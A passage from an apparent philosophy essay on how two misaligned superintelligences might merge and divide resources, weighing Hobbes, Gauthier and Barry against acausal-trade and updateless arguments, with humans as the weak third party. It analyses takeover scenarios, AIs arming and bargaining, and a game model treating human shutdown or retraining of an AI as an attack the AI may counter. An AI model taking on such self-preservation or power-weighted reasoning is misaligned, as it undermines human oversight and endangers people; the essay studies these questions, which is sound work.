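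The parties cannot learn how strong each of them was beforehand by verifying the successor better. In the running example, war leaves 80 units for the winner, so each AI expects 80 units times its estimated chance of winning. A deal that both prefer exists only if these expectations add up to no more than 100 units, so the two estimates can add up to at most 125%. If A thinks it has an 80% chance and B thinks it has a 50% chance, A wants at least 64 units and B at least 40, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both.

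The AIs could try to resolve their disagreement by sharing information, but Fearon's point about private information applies too. A's advantage may come from a weapon that works only while B doesn't know about it. B could bind itself to offer better terms if an inspection confirmed the weapon, but A's offer to be inspected might reveal what to look for. Critch's method of settling bets wouldn't help either, because a machine that prevents the war never observes who would have won it. The AIs could simulate the war instead, but they would have to enter their secrets into the simulation. Critch notes that a party may have a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement.

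If the terms depend on each party's strength, the parties also have a reason to arm before they negotiate. Under Nash's rule with war as the baseline, A receives 80 times its chance of victory plus 10 units. Raising that chance from 60% to 70% increases A's share from 58 to 66, so A would spend almost 8 units on weapons to achieve that increase. B has the same incentive. If each spends 5 units and their efforts cancel out, they end up with 53 and 37 instead of 58 and 42, so even with the merger they waste 10 units on weapons.

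Two AIs might avoid an arms race by meeting early and calculating how it would end, but only if each could trust the other's figures and stop the other from arming in the meantime. In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, both countries are already full of new weapons when the AIs make their deal. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the two weaker AIs build their arsenals partly to have something to bargain with.

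### AIs without a utility function

The theorems assume that each party has a utility function to put into the sum. *AI 2027* does not assume this about Agent-4, the American AI from which the racing ending develops. Agent-4 has conflicting drives and does not know which of them are its real goals. It postpones the question by giving its successor the single task of making the world safe for Agent-4. Two AIs like this could build a joint successor to protect them both while they worked out what they wanted. They could still bargain over territory or computing power, but no weighted sum of utilities would describe the result.

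Human parties have a similar difficulty. Critch observes that people find it notoriously hard to state their utility functions, so a shared machine would probably have to learn them. The parties might then try to mislead the machine about how much its decisions affect them.

The beliefs of current language models are in doubt, as well as their goals. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the internal states of several models while they played games, including repeated two-choice games with random payoffs, a simplified form of poker, and Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that it doesn't know a secret word. The paper's subtitle attributes the models' difficulties to "broken links between observations, beliefs, and actions". Critch's machine has to use each party's own beliefs, but if a model's internal states point to one estimate and its moves to another, it isn't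 clear which the machine should use. The researchers chose the models partly for how much computing power the models required, so the findings may not carry over to the strongest systems.

This obstacle may not last. If AIs gain a lot by merging, their developers, or the AIs themselves, will have a reason to make their objectives explicit and easy to combine. A paperclip maximiser could do this more easily than an AI that tries to serve what people care about, so the AIs with the simplest goals might be able to merge first.

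## Which conception a power-weighted merger implements

Critch's theorem covers every efficient machine that two parties could build together, whatever their reasons for agreeing. Two AIs with equal chances of winning a war could settle on a 50-50 split, and an arbitrator who ignored their weapons could recommend the same split. The successors built under these two agreements could run identical code, so nobody could tell from the code which conception of justice the agreement was based on.

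In the running example, we could infer even less from the weights. Because A and B value every unit equally, equal weights are compatible with a 60-40, 58-42 or 50-50 split, so the AIs would have to settle the division separately.

Whether a merger implements mutual advantage or impartiality depends on how the parties arrived at its terms. The dispute between the two conceptions suggests five tests: where the weights come from, what baseline the parties used, who counts as a party, why each complies, and what happens when power shifts. Applying these tests to A and B means inferring what the theories of Hobbes, Gauthier and Barry imply, since none of them wrote about merging machines. By that inference, Alexander's merger implements justice as mutual advantage, in a form much closer to Hobbes's than to Gauthier's. It also avoids one of Barry's objections to mutual advantage, because after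 a complete merger no separate party is left to break the agreement.

### The source of the weights

Alexander bases the weights on strength or the odds of victory alone. In a passage that Nielsen quotes in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality* (1994), Barry wanted an agreement reached under "conditions that do not allow for bargaining power to be translated into advantage". Weighting by the odds of victory translates bargaining power into advantage about as directly as possible. If the paperclip AI's chance of winning rose from 60% to 70%, its share would also rise by ten percentage points.

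A 60-40 split could also come from impartial reasoning. Suppose A acted for 60 million people and B for 40 million, and each would use its units to support the people it acted for. An impartial arbitrator might then recommend 60-40 because it gives each person the same amount. The split would be impartial even if A also happened to have a 60% chance of winning a war.

Finding out where the weights came from requires asking how the terms would have changed under different facts. If better weapons would have got A a larger share, the weights came from military power. If not, the terms could still follow Gauthier's conception rather than Barry's, because Gauthier's rule ignores gains from attacking but rewards a party that can do well alone. When A could produce 60 units alone and B only 30, his rule gives the same 65-35 split as Nash's, and Barry's parties could ask why the difference in what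 they can produce alone should affect their shares.

### What the threat of war buys

The table shows how four rules would divide the 100 units. Barry gives no formula for shares, so the last division is only an illustration. It treats A and B alike and gives H the 2 units it could live well on. Cross accepts that any theory of justice has to structure discussion more than it dictates conclusions, but he thinks the framework it provides must still be convincing.

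| Rule | Starting point | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the odds of victory | A's 60% chance of winning | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Nash's rule | War | 58 | 42 | 0 |
| Gauthier's rule | Each left alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| An impartial division (illustrative) | Claims that do not depend on power | 49 | 49 | 2 |

The 60-40 and 58-42 divisions both depend on A's chance of winning a war. War would leave A with 48 units on average and B with 32, and an agreement saves the 20 that the fighting would destroy. Nash's rule gives each AI 10 of those 20, whereas Alexander's formula follows the odds of winning and gives A 12 and B 8. One could defend Alexander's division because it gives each AI 25% more than it could expect from war. But A needs B's signature to save the 20 units just as much as B needs A's. A's weapons have already raised its share by determining what each side would get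 from a war, and Alexander's formula uses them again to divide the savings.

A's threat of war gains it 8 units, moving the split from 50-50 to 58-42. If the alternative to agreement were living apart in peace, each side's fallback would be 45 units. The threat raises A's fallback to 48 and lowers B's to 32. Under Nash's rule, A gains half of the rise in its own fallback and half of the fall in B's. It therefore gains 1.5 units because war would be slightly better for it than peace, and 6.5 because war would be much worse for B. About four fifths of A's gain comes from the harm it could do to B.

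A's last concession, from 50 to 49, is unrelated to B's strength. A and B each give one unit to a third party that can neither help nor hinder them, which changes the division from 50-50 to 49-49-2. A still does slightly better than the 48 it could expect from war, so the impartial division also passes the basic test of mutual advantage. A would prefer war only if its chance of victory rose above 61.25%. But A and B would each rather have 50, and nothing in their own aims gives them a reason to accept 49.

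### Hobbes's merger and Gauthier's

Hobbes holds in *Leviathan* that nobody suffers an injury from something that accords with his own declared will. He also thinks that fear does not invalidate a covenant, so he would find no injustice in 60-40, 58-42 or 50-50, as long as B agreed. His theory permits weighting by the odds but does not require it, and the formula itself comes from Alexander.

*Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) does not permit it, because Gauthier rules out war as a starting point for bargaining. He took his proviso from Robert Nozick's interpretation of John Locke, who said that people who acquire things should leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier used the proviso against two rival accounts of where bargaining begins. The economist James Buchanan (not Allen Buchanan, who defended subject-centred justice) began from whatever would happen if the parties did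 not cooperate. Harsanyi began from the threat point, where each party carries out its threat.

If A has a 60% chance of victory, these two accounts give the same starting point, because A would attack if talks failed. If the chance is 55%, the starting points differ. A would then rather live in peace than fight, so James Buchanan's starting point is 45 units each, and sharing the gains equally leads to a 50-50 split. On Harsanyi's account, A could still bind itself to a threat of war, and the terms would be 54-46. Gauthier would accept the 50-50 split but not James Buchanan's reason for it, which would no longer hold once A became strong enough to profit from an attack.

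Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology. In his view, these undermine the equal rationality of persons that an impartial morality depends on. A's military lead is presumably one such difference.

Two AIs that followed Gauthier would also negotiate differently, by comparing what each could produce without the other. Neither would gain by displaying its weapons. If A could hold 49 units alone instead of 45, its share would rise from 50 to 52, giving it a reason to become more productive. Raising its chance of victory to 70% would not increase its share, but it would give A a reason to abandon Gauthier's rules and fight.

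Gauthier claims that the proviso satisfies a standard of impartiality, so he might call a 50-50 merger impartial too. But his standard removes only the advantages that come from making others worse off. Under Barry's standard, the advantages A would gain just by being more productive are also open to challenge.

### Whether H is a party

Only the 49-49-2 division gives H anything. In Hobbes's terms, H could receive something from A and B only as a gift, because in a contract each side transfers a right to the other and H has none that they want. Hobbes lists several reasons for making gifts, including the hope of friendship or service, a reputation for charity, relief from the pain of compassion and a reward in heaven. None of these would obviously move a paperclip maximiser. Hobbes also holds that a promise to give something later does not bind the giver, but words that transfer it now do.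 If A and B did want to provide for H, they would therefore have to write the provision into the successor when they built it, because H could not rely on a statement that they intended to help later.

Even a written provision would give H no standing of its own. Hobbes describes a master who orders his servant to give money to a stranger. If the servant does not pay, the stranger bears the loss, but the servant wrongs only the master, because the servant had no obligation to the stranger. By the same reasoning, a successor that ignored its instructions about H would wrong only A and B. Since A and B would no longer exist, there would seem to be no one who could complain.

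Gauthier's proviso may not protect H. He uses it to introduce individual rights to person and property, so on a broad reading it would protect H even without a contract. If H held 2 units of its own, the proviso would forbid A and B to take them, because they would better themselves by leaving H worse off. But Gauthier also calls the proviso the basis of market and cooperative interaction, and H takes part in neither. His remark that some beings fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality favours this narrower reading, on which the proviso does not cover H.

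The wider reading would help H only a little. The proviso forbids some kinds of taking but does not require giving, so if H starts with nothing, it gets nothing. It also compares A and B's position with what they would have had without H. If H is a human community living on land that the AIs want as raw material, the AIs could say that they would have had the land without H. They might have to leave the community's crops alone, which would not exist without H, but the community's hold on the land would be much less secure.

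Alexander's essay suggests two other ways weak parties might count. In his speculation about a pact among superintelligences in different universes, mortals may get "provisional pact membership" if they do what its members want in universes those members cannot reach. This is mutual advantage again, since the mortals have to be useful. He also expects the pact's combined values to include concern for mortals, because some members' creators will have had altruistic values. These mortals need not contribute anything, but they count only because a member cares about them. If A cared about H and received 60 units, it could have the successor spend 2 of them on H. H's share would then depend on both A's preferences and A's weapons.

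Impartiality admits H more easily, though not in every version. Nielsen discusses Will Kymlicka's objection to theories that define justice by what people could agree on. Infants, people with severe mental impairments and animals cannot make agreements, so an agreement among impartial people might leave out some of the same beings that bargaining leaves out. Scanlon thought that a being that can feel pain has a centre of consciousness, and that the idea of justifying something to it therefore makes sense. Nielsen replies that a being can feel pain without being able to understand a justification. Kymlicka's solution is to give equal weight to everyone's interests, whether or not they can make agreements.

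On Kymlicka's version, H counts if its life can go better or worse, even if H is a herd of animals. But this standard puts the claims of A and B in doubt, because a paperclip maximiser, if it has no conscious experience, may have aims without having a life that goes well or badly. An impartialist who accepts this standard might recognise only H's claim to its 2 units and see no injustice between A and B however they divided the other 98.

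### Why each side complies

Before the merger, A and B comply because each expects more from the deal than from war. Neither has to care whether the terms are fair. Alexander also recommends his larger pact as better "in a purely selfish sense" than staying out. An AI with Barry's motive, the desire to act in ways it could justify to others, would have asked whether B could reasonably reject 40%, and would not have accepted B's fear of losing a war as an answer.

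After the merger, the successor keeps to the terms by doing what it wants. It and any copies it makes of itself are therefore closer to Hobbes's bees and ants than to his human subjects. He thought that bees and ants can live together without a government partly because their common good does not differ from their private good. People's private good does differ from the common good, so they need a covenant and a power to enforce it. Hobbes says that the covenant creates "a real unity of them all", which is more than consent, but his subjects still have their own desires and can rebel.

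Hobbes also distinguishes just actions from just people. Someone who does no wrong only because he is afraid is guiltless, but he is not a just man, because apparent benefit, not justice, guides his will. So on Hobbes's account, A and B could make and keep a just covenant without either being just. The successor keeps the terms without fearing anyone or wanting to justify them to anyone. Signing the merger therefore counts as mutual advantage under the test of motive, but what the successor does afterwards fits neither conception.

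### Fixing one moment's balance of power

Barry thought that mutual advantage ties the terms of an agreement to the balance of power. Otherwise, as Nielsen quotes him, those with more power than their share reflected would have "an incentive to seek to upset" the agreement. A complete merger of A and B prevents this, because neither remains to grow stronger and demand new terms. The Foole's question also no longer arises, because there is no partner left to cheat. Both conclusions assume that no hidden copy of either parent survives and that the successor's goals do not change.

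The merger answers Barry's argument from stability, but only in a limited way. Barry objected that the self-interest that leads people to accept the terms also gives them a reason to break them. The merger removes A and B, the two agents that might have broken the terms, without giving either a better reason to keep them.

The drawback of merging is that the balance of power at signing permanently determines the division. Under Nash's rule, A's threat gives its aim an additional 8% of whatever the successor has, compared with an equal division. If the successor's resources later grew a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, that would be 8,000 units, even if the military lead behind the threat had lasted only a month. Had the AIs signed a treaty and remained separate, B might have caught up and asked for better terms. Even the weaker prince in Hobbes's example, who must keep a disadvantageous peace,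 may return to war if he has a new and just cause of fear. The thumbtack AI gives up that possibility when it merges.

The date of signing therefore matters a great deal. Suppose A expects its chance of victory to rise from 60% to 70% within a year. Under Nash's rule, A could then get 66 units instead of 58, so it would rather wait. B would want to sign at once, or might attack before its chances fell. If both could foresee the change, they might agree today on a share between 58 and 66 for A. Those terms would reflect both their current relative power and how they expect it to change.

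An impartialist need not object to permanent terms, because terms that nobody could reasonably reject may deserve to last. But a party could reasonably demand more of terms it can never reopen, since any mistake in them will last too. A and B could instruct the successor to review the division from time to time. The successor could not measure the parties' strength again, because neither aim would have forces of its own. It would need some other standard, such as how much each aim could still gain from extra resources. To choose that standard, A and B would have to answer the question they had avoided by using the odds of victory.

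### Truce or justice

Some critics would say that a power-weighted merger does not count as justice on any conception, and that A and B have agreed only to a truce. Kymlicka, quoted by Nielsen, writes that by the standards of everyday morality, mutual advantage is "an alternative to justice" and not a different theory of what justice is. Barry allowed that it was a kind of justice, but Cross treats this as a concession about words, like allowing that a child's plastic hammer could, at a stretch, be called a hammer.

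The word "truce" suits a treaty better than a merger. Rawls used "modus vivendi" for arrangements like a treaty between two states that would each pursue their aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. Two AIs that divided the universe and kept their weapons would be in this position. Hobbes would say they were still at war, since each would remain ready to fight. After a complete merger, neither A nor B remains to fight the other, so by his definition the war between them is over.

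The merger ends the fighting permanently, so a critic who calls it a truce must be objecting to its terms. The 60-40 division matches what the fighting would have produced on average. Rawls's objection to threat advantage applies to such a settlement whether it is permanent or temporary.

A Hobbesian can reply that justice consists in keeping valid covenants and that there is no further standard these terms could fail. Nielsen cites James Buchanan as asking why anyone should care about moral equality. Barry responded that Hobbesians merely assert that only self-interest is rational, and that one could equally assert that it is rational to care about what one can defend impartially. He admitted that he could not prove this, but he thought it relevant that nearly all human beings care about defending their actions without simply appealing to power.

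We can't infer what a paperclip maximiser cares about from what nearly all human beings care about. Barry's argument gives people some reason to judge the merger by an impartial standard, but it gives A no reason to adopt it. Nielsen similarly thinks that Kymlicka's appeal to everyday morality begs the question against theorists who are willing to give up much of it.

The Hobbesian also argues on practical grounds that B should accept Nash's terms. If A had a 70% chance of victory, holding out for 50-50 would lead to a war worth 24 units to B, while Nash's terms would give it 34. B would have good reason to sign, and anyone who cared about its aims would advise it to. But that advice wouldn't imply that A is entitled to those terms, just as advising a family to pay a ransom doesn't imply that the kidnapper is entitled to the money.

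Someone who accepts Hobbes's view of the deal between A and B still cannot extend it to H. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians hold that moral norms get their force from the idea of contract or mutual agreement. H has made no agreement with the successor, and nothing assures H that the successor will leave it alone. In Hobbes's terms, the merger ends the war between A and B but leaves H in the condition of war, facing a single opponent it cannot resist.

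## Whether uncertainty about one's own power leads to impartial weights

A power-weighted merger gives the weaker party only what its strength can secure. Later in the same essay, Alexander suggests that a strong AI might have a selfish reason to offer more, because it could have been the weak one. If he is right, self-interested AIs might reach terms like Barry's without sharing Barry's motive.

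### From a coin toss to a pact

Alexander's argument starts from counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in decision theory. God tells you that He tossed a coin and it came up heads, and He asks you for $5. He says that if it had come up tails, He would have given you $1,000,000, but only if He had predicted that you would pay the $5 after heads. His predictions are always right.

Paying now costs you $5 and brings you nothing. But before the toss, someone who would pay could expect $499,997.50 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5), while someone who would refuse could expect nothing. Alexander says most people aren't tempted to pay. Yet anyone designing an AI before the toss would probably program it to pay, and he thinks the same reasoning suggests becoming someone who would pay. Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it sticks to the policy that looked best before it learned how things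 turned out.

Alexander then replaces the coin with wealth. A poor man tells a rich man that God decided which of them would be rich, and that before God decided, he resolved to give to the other if he were the rich one, provided the other would have done the same for him. The rich man is now like someone whose coin came up heads. He thinks this brings us most of the way to Rawls's veil of ignorance and to morality. He admits that he passes over whether the poor man can predict the rich man's choices, and whether the poor man made any such resolution before he knew he was poor.

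Superintelligences might be better at making these predictions. Alexander combines the puzzle with acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate make a deal by predicting each other. In his example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can think of a deal, use the simulation to check that the other would accept and keep it, and then cooperate. Superintelligences in separate universes could do the same. One that wants paperclips might spare a small civilisation in its own universe, and in return one that cares about sentient beings would turn an uninhabited star in its universe into paperclips. Alexander expects them to save effort by merging their values instead of working out every trade, so they would all adopt some average of their values.

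The pact could average its members' values in proportion to their strength, as in the 60-40 mix. But a strong member might regard its strength as luck and give weaker members extra weight, so that it does better in the cases where it is weak. Alexander adds that this might make the pact's values easier to calculate. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which he identifies with the moral law, at least as utilitarians understand it.

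The last step drops the condition that someone be willing and able to join the pact, because utilitarians want to maximise everyone's utility. Alexander also says that joining is always better for a superintelligence in selfish terms. That may be true before it knows how strong it is, but one that already knows it is strong could do worse under the raised weights than by staying out.

### How much insurance a strong AI would want

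The argument treats extra weight for the weak as a kind of insurance, so the amount should depend on how likely the AI thinks it is to need it. Suppose one party will control 100 units and another will control none. Before an AI learns which party it is, it gives probability q to being the weak one. It must choose how many units, t, the strong party will hand over, and it can rely on the other AI to follow the same policy if their positions are reversed. If u is its utility function, it chooses t to maximise

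(1 − q) × u(100 − t) + q × u(t)

The table gives the transfer it would choose under the three utility functions used earlier.

| Chance of being weak (q) | Utility is the number of units | Utility is the square root | Utility is the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any amount | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 0 | 30.8 | 40 |
| 25% | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

With logarithmic utility, an AI that gives itself a chance q of being the weak party would assign that party a fraction q of the units. With square-root utility, the fraction is q² ÷ [q² + (1 − q)²], which falls much faster as q shrinks. The AI would hand over 2 units, the amount H could live well on, only if it put its chance of being weak at 12.5% or more. With logarithmic utility, 2% would be enough.

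Treutlein (2023) derives the same square-root formula for a related case in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Two kinds of agents with different values live in separate universes, and each agent assigns probability q to any other agent having the other kind of values. The gain from cooperating also shrinks as q falls. Compared with not cooperating, an agent gains 41% in expected utility when q is 50%, 5.4% when q is 25% and 0.6% when q is 10%. So an AI that thinks it was always likely to be strong would choose a small transfer and would lose little without an agreement.

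A paperclip maximiser belongs in the first column, so it gains nothing by moving units from cases where it is strong to cases where it is weak. If it had an even chance of being A or B, it would expect 50 units from either a 58-42 division or an equal one. Even an AI whose utility was the square root of its units would expect only about 0.3% more utility from the equal division.

Counterfactual mugging seems more compelling than this because its prize is so large. Each dollar paid after heads brings $200,000 after tails, so someone who values every dollar equally should accept the arrangement if the chance of tails is above about 1 in 200,000. A transfer between AIs usually has no such multiplier. If q is 10%, a paperclip maximiser would agree to hand over a unit of resources only if it did more than nine times as much for the weak party's aim as for the strong party's. That could justify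 giving each AI the resources that suit it best, but not equal weights.

### One sum for cooperators across a large universe

In a large enough universe, the cases in which a given kind of AI is weak may exist somewhere. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argued that this gives agents a reason to help one another even if they can never meet. He started from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. Suppose twenty people each receive a letter offering a choice between taking $5 and giving every other participant $2, and they cannot communicate. Because they reason alike, one person's decision to give is evidence that the others will give too. If they all give, each gets $38 instead of $5.

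Oesterheld thinks distant parts of the universe probably contain agents who reason as we do but want different things. If we promote their aims here, we have evidence that they are promoting ours there. This argument requires less than Alexander's version of acausal trade, because nobody has to simulate a particular partner.

Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Suppose two cooperators in similar situations each slightly favour their own aims. Each will sometimes take a benefit for itself when it could have given the other a slightly larger one, and over many such choices both will do worse. He had no formal proof that biased weights are always wasteful. Treutlein later proved a closely related result, that cooperators reach a Pareto optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

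The word "impartially" suggests a stronger standard here than Oesterheld proposes. He considers a compromise between a beggar and a millionaire that gives their preferences equal weight. The millionaire would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little back, so she would have no reason to take part. He therefore wants everyone to gain equally from the compromise, and suggests that the gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources each set of values contributes. On Barry's view, the beggar could ask why the millionaire's starting wealth should count at all. Oesterheld's standard is closer to Gauthier's, since it shares the gains from cooperation and leaves most of the earlier inequality in place.

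Treutlein also objects to adding up utilities after putting them on a common scale, because some members could end up worse off than with no compromise. He suggests that cooperators might settle on Nash's rule instead, but finds that under this rule a group of members can sometimes do better by leaving and cooperating only with each other. The strong members Alexander describes might therefore prefer a smaller pact.

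The weights also depend on when the cooperators choose them. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each receive control of a cake machine tomorrow. One enjoys strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send cake to itself or send 20% more to the other, but they don't yet know which flavour the machines make. Suppose both flavours are equally likely and an agent can send itself exactly one cake.

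If the two agents choose equal weights today, all the cake will go to whoever likes the flavour more. Each agent then has an even chance of getting 2.2 cakes of its favourite flavour, so its expected utility is 2.2, compared with 1.5 if it kept its own cake. But if the machines turn out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing. If they had waited to choose until they knew the flavour, they might have doubled the weight on the strawberry lover's utility, and each would have sent the other 1.2 cakes. Oesterheld thinks they should commit today and keep to it. Someone who looks only at tomorrow's situation could, with equal justification, call the unequal weights fairer.

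### No given starting point

Carlsmith thinks this is a general problem for updateless reasoning. A puzzle like counterfactual mugging has a clear starting point, before God tosses a fair coin. But an agent making real decisions already knows a great deal about its situation and has no obvious point to rewind to. It could use what it knows now, what it knew at some time in the past, or an abstract prior, meaning a set of probabilities assigned before any evidence. Carlsmith isn't objecting to updateless behaviour as such, since he is generally happy to pay in puzzles of this kind. He made a similar complaint about Gauthier's imaginary bargain.

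Suppose a strong AI had a 50% chance of being weak, judging by what it knew when it was first switched on. Its designers knew more about its rivals and would have put the chance at 5%. With square-root utility, the AI's estimate gives the weak party 50 of the 100 units, while the designers' estimate gives the same party less than a third of one unit. If the AI may choose the starting point from which the chance is estimated, it can choose one at which it was already certain to be strong.

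Going back further, to before the AI existed, would remove more of its advantages. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Acausal trade* that self-interest gives no reason to go back that far. He imagines an agent learning that it had an even chance of being created with entirely different values. An agent can profit from committing, before the coin toss, to pay in counterfactual mugging, but it could not have committed to anything before it existed. Once it exists, its values are settled and it would gain nothing from the agreement.

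Armstrong's argument leaves some of Alexander's intact. An AI that starts out weak, or doesn't yet know how strong its rivals are, can still insure itself against staying weak. But a paperclip maximiser can't insure itself against having been built to want thumbtacks, because its goal is already set.

Armstrong also allows some exceptions. An agent might be unsure whether it is the real agent or a simulation that is still negotiating. A large network of agents might enforce the agreement. Or the worlds in which the agent never existed might be real, and it might care what happens in them. Alexander assumes something like this last exception. The deal is then acausal trade between existing agents, and q depends on how often AIs with a given aim are weak in the universes that exist.

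This partly answers Carlsmith, because it replaces a choice of starting point with a question of fact. But nobody knows the answer, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be one half. If AIs that want paperclips usually win, their q is low everywhere. Treutlein's model also assumes that all agents have a common prior, and he warns that the analysis could fail without one.

### Beings that could never have been strong

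Ordinary acausal trade offers H little benefit. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *acausal trade*, it works only if the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger. Oesterheld's theory is more favorable to H because it does not require the beings one helps to be able to help in return.

He illustrates this with people on a long ladder. Each can take $2 or give $5 to the next person down. Nobody can repay the person above, so nobody has an ordinary reason to give. But if they don't know their positions and all reason alike, each should give, because giving is evidence that the person above will give too. The last person receives $5 even though they can't help anyone.

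The arrangement can collapse if they know their positions. Nobody is above the first person, so she keeps her $2. The second person foresees this and keeps his, and so does everyone below him, unless they all committed to the arrangement before learning their positions. Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a civilisation that meets a much more primitive one. It has a reason not to destroy the weaker civilisation if it doesn't know whether a stronger one exists that reasons the same way. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would have no such reason unless it had made an earlier commitment.

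H could therefore benefit from a merged AI's uncertainty about what else exists, despite having nothing to offer. This improves on Gauthier's theory. But Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude anyone who does not reason superrationally, because every cooperator knows that such a rule will never apply to it. A human community might qualify for inclusion if some of its members reasoned this way and would act on it, but a herd of animals would not.

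Critch has proposed a broader form of agreement called acausal normalcy. He thinks one-to-one trades between distant civilisations matter less than norms that nearly all of them would accept. Each civilisation could find these norms without simulating the others, by working out arguments about what civilisations in general would endorse, roughly as moral philosophers already do. He expects the norms to include respect for boundaries, from an animal's cell membranes and skin to a country's borders. For example, a person should get consent before entering someone's home, and an alien civilisation should get ours before visiting Earth.

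A norm of this kind might stop a merged AI from taking what H already holds, but it would not oblige the AI to give H anything. Critch doesn't explain how much say the weak would have in setting the norms. He also strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms, and he does not offer them as a solution to AI safety.

Alexander gives a third reason why his pact would care about mortals, besides some members' altruistic values and provisional membership for useful mortals. A mortal species may one day build a superintelligence that joins the pact. That superintelligence might care about its creators and refuse to join unless the members had treated them well. Since the members can predict this, they have a reason to treat the species well before it builds a superintelligence.

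Animals that will never build an AI cannot benefit from that reason, and they cannot earn membership in the pact by understanding and carrying out its members' wishes. They have to rely on some member caring about them. The same is true of a human community that a merged AI could permanently prevent from building a rival. If the AI can decide whether H ever becomes strong, H's potential strength gives the AI a reason to keep H weak as well as a reason to be kind.

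### Insurance and impartiality

The best argument that insurance can amount to impartiality is that it can pass some of the same tests. If q is 50% and the AI dislikes risk, it chooses an equal division, as an impartial arbitrator might. If it is updateless, it keeps to that division after learning that it is strong, and better weapons would not increase its share. Barry complained that people who seek their own advantage will demand new terms when power shifts, but this AI would not. Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining someone who does not know whose position they will occupy. Oesterheld notes that updateless reasoning tells the agent to actually act on such a standpoint, even after it knows its position.

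The AI's motive is still selfish, but Rawls's parties also pursue their own interests, and the veil still makes their choice impartial. If an AI really reasoned from behind an equally thick veil, its selfishness would not make its choice any less impartial than theirs.

But a selfish AI has no reason to accept such a veil. Harsanyi gives everyone an equal chance of occupying each position because he wants to treat everyone's interests equally. An AI that is buying insurance uses its best estimate of the risk. If that estimate is 10%, an AI with square-root utility gives the weak party 1.2 units, and it has made no mistake. Telling it to use 50% instead amounts to asking it to be impartial.

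Insurance also leaves out anyone whose position the AI could not have occupied. Vanderschraaf's provider-recipient game similarly leaves out people who will never be able to provide. Including either group requires some uncertainty that hides how they differ from those already included, or some concern for them.

Barry would have rejected the argument even with q at 50%. He objected to the veil because people behind it may accept a gamble that some of them are bound to lose. The strawberry lover who gets no cake made a good bet, and Oesterheld thinks it should honor that bet. On Barry's test, it could still ask the others to justify leaving it with nothing, and the fact that it once had a good chance of winning would not be enough.

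Barry's objection is less decisive between two AIs that actually made the agreement before they knew their strength. Each accepted a risk and had a fair chance of benefiting, and many people would think the loser should keep its word. The objection is much stronger on behalf of H, which never accepted such a risk. The AIs would be telling H that they had considered how they would want to be treated if they were weak, and had concluded that they would probably never be weak.

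## Humans as the weak party, proposals and experiments of 2024 to 2026

An AI that is sure it will never be weak has little reason to insure itself against weakness, so humans would need another way to secure a share. Under justice as mutual advantage, they get one only if the AI gains from trading with them or would lose more than it gained by attacking them. Otherwise, they depend on the AI caring about them or accepting that they have claims.

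### Legal rights and the gains from trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to protect humans by giving AIs legal rights. Under current law an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has a reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side chooses whether to attack, counting shutdown and retraining as attacks by humans. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

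Whether a right not to be deleted would help depends heavily on the numbers. With that right in place, humans could put AIs to work, keep 3,500 units and leave the AIs 1,500, which is more than the AIs would get from a war. But if a one-sided attack brought in 3,999 units instead of 5,000, humans could not leave the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone. Humans also lose whatever such a right gives to AIs, so AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring it.

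Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce that contract. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. In their model, each trade like the vaccine one is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have got by attacking.

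That calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 units, and attacking is better. Peace is better only if the reduction per trade is below 0.06%. A small chance after each trade that there will never be another has the same effect as discounting.

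The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 units, however much the attacker has already earned from trade. If an AI could keep its earlier profits, it would compare the gains from attacking with the gains from future trades. It might then attack even after a long and profitable peace if it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades.

Even when trade is the better option, a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so each side needs some confidence that the other will trade. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 units to each side, each should choose it only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. At 10,000 units, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because that sacrifice would make humans' peaceful intentions easier to believe.

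The argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. Salib and Goldstein see that as an advantage, because people seldom grant rights out of kindness when it means giving something up, as factory farming shows. But humans' capacity to suffer plays no part in the argument either, because the AIs leave humans alone in order to profit from trade.

### Predators that spare their prey

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) starts with an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If governments can punish theft at an acceptable cost, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish and asks what else might restrain it.

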